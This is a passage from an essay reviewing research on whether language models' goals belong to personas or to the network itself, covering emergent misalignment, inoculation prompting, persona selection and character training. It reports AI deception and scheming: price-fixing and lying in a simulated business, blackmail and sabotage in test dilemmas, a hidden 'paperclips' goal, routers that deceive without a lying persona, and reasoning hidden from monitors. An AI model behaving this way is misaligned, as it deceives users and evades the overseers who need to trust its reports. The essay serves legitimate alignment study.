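Some explanations don't involve a persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

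A better test keeps the code the same and changes the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. We would expect this if the model draws conclusions about the code's author, since a teacher who writes insecure code on request isn't malicious.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and leaving it out when testing the model. This largely prevented the misalignment. Perhaps the instruction accounted for the malice, so training did little to change how the model wrote without it. But Tan and colleagues also suggest an explanation that involves no author, in which the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes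 the model's general behavior less. The method also works for harmless traits. A model trained on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", learned to use capitals but still answered in English when tested without the instruction.

The second explanation covers more cases. It can explain why a change spreads beyond the training examples, but not why training on insecure code leads to praise for Nazis in particular. Explaining that requires an account of which behaviours the model groups together, and one plausible account is that it groups them by type of author.

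Dubiński and colleagues have since found that the educational framing hides the problem without fully removing it. After training on the educational examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, for instance by mentioning an educational purpose. This counts against the idea that the model had inferred a well-meaning author, because a reminder of the harmless purpose should not produce malicious answers. The researchers suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. That would fit Andreas's account, which ties each agent to a context, but it is hard to distinguish from a learned association between a type of prompt and bad behaviour.

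### What the model treats as true during role-play

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model writing as a persona such as Charles Darwin also represents the persona's mistaken beliefs as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures and five were characters typical of a period, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they collected false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, and false statements that the persona would have rejected. They used a truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false sentences, to measure whether the model represented each statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

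The researchers compared light fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers with "character training", a longer process based on a written description of the character's voice and worldview. They included a model with emergent misalignment, produced by training on bad medical advice. To test how firmly each model held to a false claim, they had it start by asserting the claim, then told it that many experts disagree.

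| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others because it concerns harmful falsehoods rather than the beliefs of a historical persona. Its +0.28 is for statements that deny atrocities or praise the perpetrators. Many of these express approval as well as a factual claim, so the probe may partly be measuring a change in attitude.

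Most surprisingly, the model fine-tuned on personas identified itself as the right character 98% of the time, but usually withdrew the character's mistaken claims when challenged, often while staying in character. After learning to write as Darwin, it represented Darwin's errors as only slightly closer to true than before.

C1 still has some support, because the model distinguished errors a persona would make from other errors. After persona fine-tuning, it defended 14% of the falsehoods the persona believed, but only 0.5% of those the persona would have rejected. The truth probe showed a similar difference for every method of inducing a persona, including a simple prompt. Much of this difference may reflect the persona's historical period more than the individual. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama biographical facts about the wrong personas, the difference was still 0.67 on the probe's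 original scale, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right one. That fits the "approximate, partial" representations that Andreas described.

The results are harder to reconcile with Andreas's fourth footnote, which ascribes beliefs only to the agents a model represents in a given context. In the role-play experiment, the model was playing Darwin and nobody in the text held the modern view of the facts, yet the model still represented something close to that view. The false-belief stories don't raise this difficulty, because the "reality" in them is just what the narrator reports.

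Andreas could reply that the modern view belongs to another agent, the Assistant, which post-training had already made the model's default character. Running the experiment on a base model would help show whether the modern view comes from post-training or from the original text.

It is also unclear whether the probe measures belief. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that it may instead track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. The model defended statements with high probe scores more often (27% of the time, compared with 7% for low scores), so the probe measures something relevant to behaviour. But if that is only how widely writers accept a statement, the result doesn't contradict the footnote, because what persists when the model plays a role would be the majority opinion of the writers it learned from.

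## Does an AI assistant have intentions of its own, or only those of a character it writes?

When a model writes as Darwin but still represents the modern view of the facts, it is unclear who holds that view. The question matters more for safety when it is about goals. Suppose an AI assistant writes that it wants to avoid being shut down. If only a character in the text wants this, developers can deal with it by changing the character, but a goal that belongs to the network itself might survive that change.

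### From many authors to one Assistant

A version of Andreas's idea was circulating among alignment researchers before his paper appeared. In September 2022, a writer who goes by janus published the essay *Simulators* on the Alignment Forum. Andreas doesn't cite it. janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of rocks and of people with opposite aims, without sharing anyone's aims. janus calls the model a "simulator" and the people and things in its text "simulacra". A simulacrum can have goals, but the network doesn't share them. It would just as readily write a character with the opposite goals, or a plot twist that ruins the simulacrum's plans.

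The essay makes much the same point about goals that Andreas's fourth footnote makes about beliefs. It also allows for several agents in one text, including an implied author whose intentions differ from the characters'. But janus makes the claim only for a model that has actually learned to predict text and has no other objective.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply the idea to chatbots. They propose describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play, so that we can use ordinary words like "believes" and "wants" for the role without ascribing human characteristics to the model. They discuss apparent deception and apparent self-awareness in these terms.

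Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit Andreas and janus among others and claim no originality. They work at Anthropic, and their contribution is mainly an account of post-training. A base model can write as a great many characters. Post-training, on their view, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain what the AI assistant does. The strongest version of this treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. One can write it as

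p(persona | examples) ∝ p(persona) × p(responses in the examples | prompts, persona).

The first factor on the right comes from training on text. The second favours characters who would have responded as the examples do. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it helps explain some odd results. In a 2023 experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

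"Selection" may be a misleading word, because the training text may not have included anyone much like the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. On this view, the Assistant would get its values from those fragments, including some values its developers never intended.

The persona account also explains results more easily than it predicts them. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If training on such code had produced a careless assistant, the persona account could have explained that too. The account would be more convincing if researchers used it to forecast surprising results before running the experiments.

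### What reinforcement learning and tools change

Andreas's argument covers only training to predict text. Today's assistants also go through reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's responses or completed tasks and strengthen whatever led to high scores. A response can score highly even if no human writer would have produced it. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random settings have learned superhuman chess and Go this way, without seeing any human games. Those networks pursue a win even though they had no author to imitate.

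One of janus's arguments also fails for models trained with reinforcement learning. *Simulators* notes that a model training on text never influences its own input, because the text always continues as its human author wrote it. The model therefore gains nothing by steering the text towards an outcome. In reinforcement learning, the model's output becomes part of its later input and the outcome determines its reward, so steering can increase that reward.

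The question is more pressing when an assistant uses tools, because software carries out the commands it writes and a character's plan then has effects outside the text. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In a real market, customers would pay the higher prices whether the intention belonged to a character or to the network.

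Marks and colleagues give two reasons why an assistant's goals might still belong to its persona. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. The evidence is mixed. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers during post-training, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities. The second is that a base model already has machinery for simulating agents with all kinds of goals, and training tends to reuse existing machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, and are unsure about the second.

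A whale's flipper has the bones of a hand but no longer works as one. Reinforcement learning might similarly reshape the Assistant until it resembles no character in the training text. It would then be hard to say what distinguishes the character's goals from the network's.

### Where a goal could come from

Marks and colleagues describe several views of where an assistant's goals come from, without choosing between them. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. On this view the network has its own goals, possibly nothing like human ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. Understanding the Assistant would then not be enough to predict the system, because the network could override the character or drop it.

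At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation have goals. In the strict version of this view, a post-trained model still only predicts text, but its predictions about the Assistant have changed. A looser version allows for small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content.

The "router" view falls between these two. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona writes. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to choose whichever persona holds a particular user's attention. One persona might like arguing and another might be kind, and neither would need to care whether the user stayed. The system as a whole would still pursue engagement, even though none of its personas has that goal.

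A router could also deceive people without any persona lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a search for personas with dishonest intentions would find none. But a router this simple would probably pursue only what its training had rewarded, and might fail in unfamiliar situations.

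There may also be another character between the network and the Assistant. It could be an actor who plays the Assistant for its own reasons, or the implied author of a story in which a helpful assistant gradually goes bad. In such a story, the Assistant could be entirely sincere until the implied author wrote it differently.

### Evidence from inside the models

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines where the Assistant sits among the characters that three open models can play. According to Anthropic's summary, researchers prompted the models to adopt 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded their activations. The main direction in which the roles differed ran from fantastical characters to Assistant-like ones such as consultants and analysts. Before post-training, some of the models already had a very similar direction, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. When the researchers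 pushed the post-trained models away from the Assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily, and some invented human life stories.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. Both results support the claim that the Assistant is made from characters the base model already knew. Neither shows whether anything else in the network has goals, because a shoggoth with its own goals could also present an Assistant made from those characters. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for the persona account look stronger than it is.

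A coin-flip test gives more evidence about whether the model has preferences outside the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message in which a coin flip decides its task. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. The base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

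So post-training changed what the model predicts even when someone other than the Assistant is writing, which rules out the strictest operating-system view. A looser version could still explain the result if the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. The network might also have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, or learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Addressing the message to a fictional assistant with the opposite preferences could help separate these explanations. If the coin then landed more often on that assistant's preferred task, the model would seem to be writing stories that suit whichever assistant they contain. If it still landed more often on Claude's preferred task, leakage or a preference in the network would be more likely. Using only harmless tasks would also help, since in the published example the model may just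 be avoiding a dangerous topic.

Another observation counts against a strong shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued with lines of code. A network with its own agenda could also do this, but nothing in the output suggests such an agenda.

Post-training adds some new features, though in one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Such features often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. The small share is only mildly reassuring, because a few features could matter a lot, and nobody yet knows whether they extend the Assistant or do something separate.

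Models also have habits that persist across personas. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, had five models write posts on a simulated social network, using personas taken from a real network of AI agents. A classifier could identify the model from the wording 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, though there were many more personas to choose from. With four models on the network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. A persona therefore leaves out much of what is needed to predict how a system behaves and how others respond to it. But a model's style can attract comments without the model having a goal of attracting them. All five models had been through post-training, so some of the style that persists across personas may come from each model's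 default Assistant character.

### How far character training generalises

If the Assistant's character explains most of what an AI assistant does, then improving the character should improve behaviour in situations the training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the training data also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

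The persona account offers an explanation. Many kinds of character might pass up a chance to blackmail someone, including one who never noticed the chance, but far fewer would explain why blackmail is wrong. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with 1/28 of the data, and gave better results in a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, which supports the idea that models learn from text what AIs are like.

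The same experiments show that models do not always write as the Claude character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in fiction. After training on documents about Claude's values, models also gave different answers when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks, so they had learned about the character without always answering as Claude.

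Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The simplest version of the persona account, in which one stable character governs all of the model's behaviour, does not easily explain this. The model may have several personas that depend on context, or processes outside any persona may drive part of its behaviour. Persona drift explains some of the problem. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, the three open models stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about their own nature.

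### Representing an intention and having one

A novelist can represent a murderer's intentions in detail without intending to kill anyone. On Bratman's account of agency, which Andreas borrowed, an intention commits the agent to a course of action rather than only describing one. It persists until the agent carries it out or reconsiders, and it excludes conflicting plans. C1 and C2 could both be true of a model that has no such commitments.

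The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. Andreas's evidence doesn't refute this, because modeling a writer's intention may not amount to having the kind of intention they require.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers sets aside whether LLMs have real intentions. He argues that the LLMs we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He counts a system as having a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. He also argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, so a single network could support millions of them.

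*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would then have a quasi-desire to learn more about its users. That does make the term very broad, but experiments offer a way to distinguish LLMs from ELIZA. Researchers have changed an LLM's internal representation of a character's belief and seen its answers change to match, whereas ELIZA matched keywords to scripted replies and had no representation of its users' beliefs to change.

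*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters in these conversations are real and that it makes sense to treat them as having beliefs and desires. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), by Murray Shanahan, argues that talk of a simple chatbot's beliefs is best understood as talk about a role, but that it becomes more literal as the system gains ways to check its claims against the world. Shanahan thinks the same is true, to a degree, of goals and intentions. This fits Bratman's account fairly well, because an agent that keeps to a plan over many steps and adjusts its actions when they fail is doing much of what intentions do on that account.

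### Whose goal is making paperclips?

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, which said it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", wrote that it could be helpful while keeping this hidden, and then gave an ordinary, friendly answer. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. They think the network filled in a plausible secret for an AI character.

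The researchers' opening, like the sentence about sentient rutabagas, commits the text to a particular kind of person, in this case one with a secret. To continue the text coherently, the model only had to make up what that person was hiding.

The implied author of this text probably has no interest in paperclips and wants to write a convincing scheming AI. We could test this by changing the genre. If the secret became stolen documents in a spy story and something sillier in a comedy, the author's purpose would explain the choice. If the plan succeeded or failed according to the conventions of the genre, regardless of its merits, that would also be evidence of that purpose.

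The character in the text is the best candidate for having the goal, at least in Andreas's limited sense, because the reasoning that follows is about how to protect that goal. The friendly answer adds no evidence, since an assistant with no secret wouldn't mention paperclips either. For a stronger test, researchers could change the model's representation of the goal from paperclips to stamps, then have the character choose between plans. If it chose the plan that produced more stamps, the representation would be working as a goal within that text.

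To show that the Assistant has the goal, researchers would need to find it in ordinary conversations, where nobody has suggested a secret. The same goal should appear after many different openings, and the Assistant should favour paperclips in its choices when it has tools and an unrelated task. A secret that changed from one sample to the next would be evidence against a stable goal. We can't tell from the single published completion which of these would happen.

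A goal of the network's own would have to show up outside the Assistant's turns too. The coin-flip test suggests that a network with a paperclip goal would favour outcomes that lead to more paperclips even when writing as a user, a journalist or a programmer, and that its base model would not. The bias should also persist when researchers push the model away from the Assistant end of the axis, since otherwise it could be the Assistant's preference affecting other text. A router's goal would be harder to find, because it might appear only in which personas the model uses across many conversations.

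Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough for any of these tests. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could pursue a goal that never appears in its written reasoning, so researchers would also have to look for the goal in its activations.
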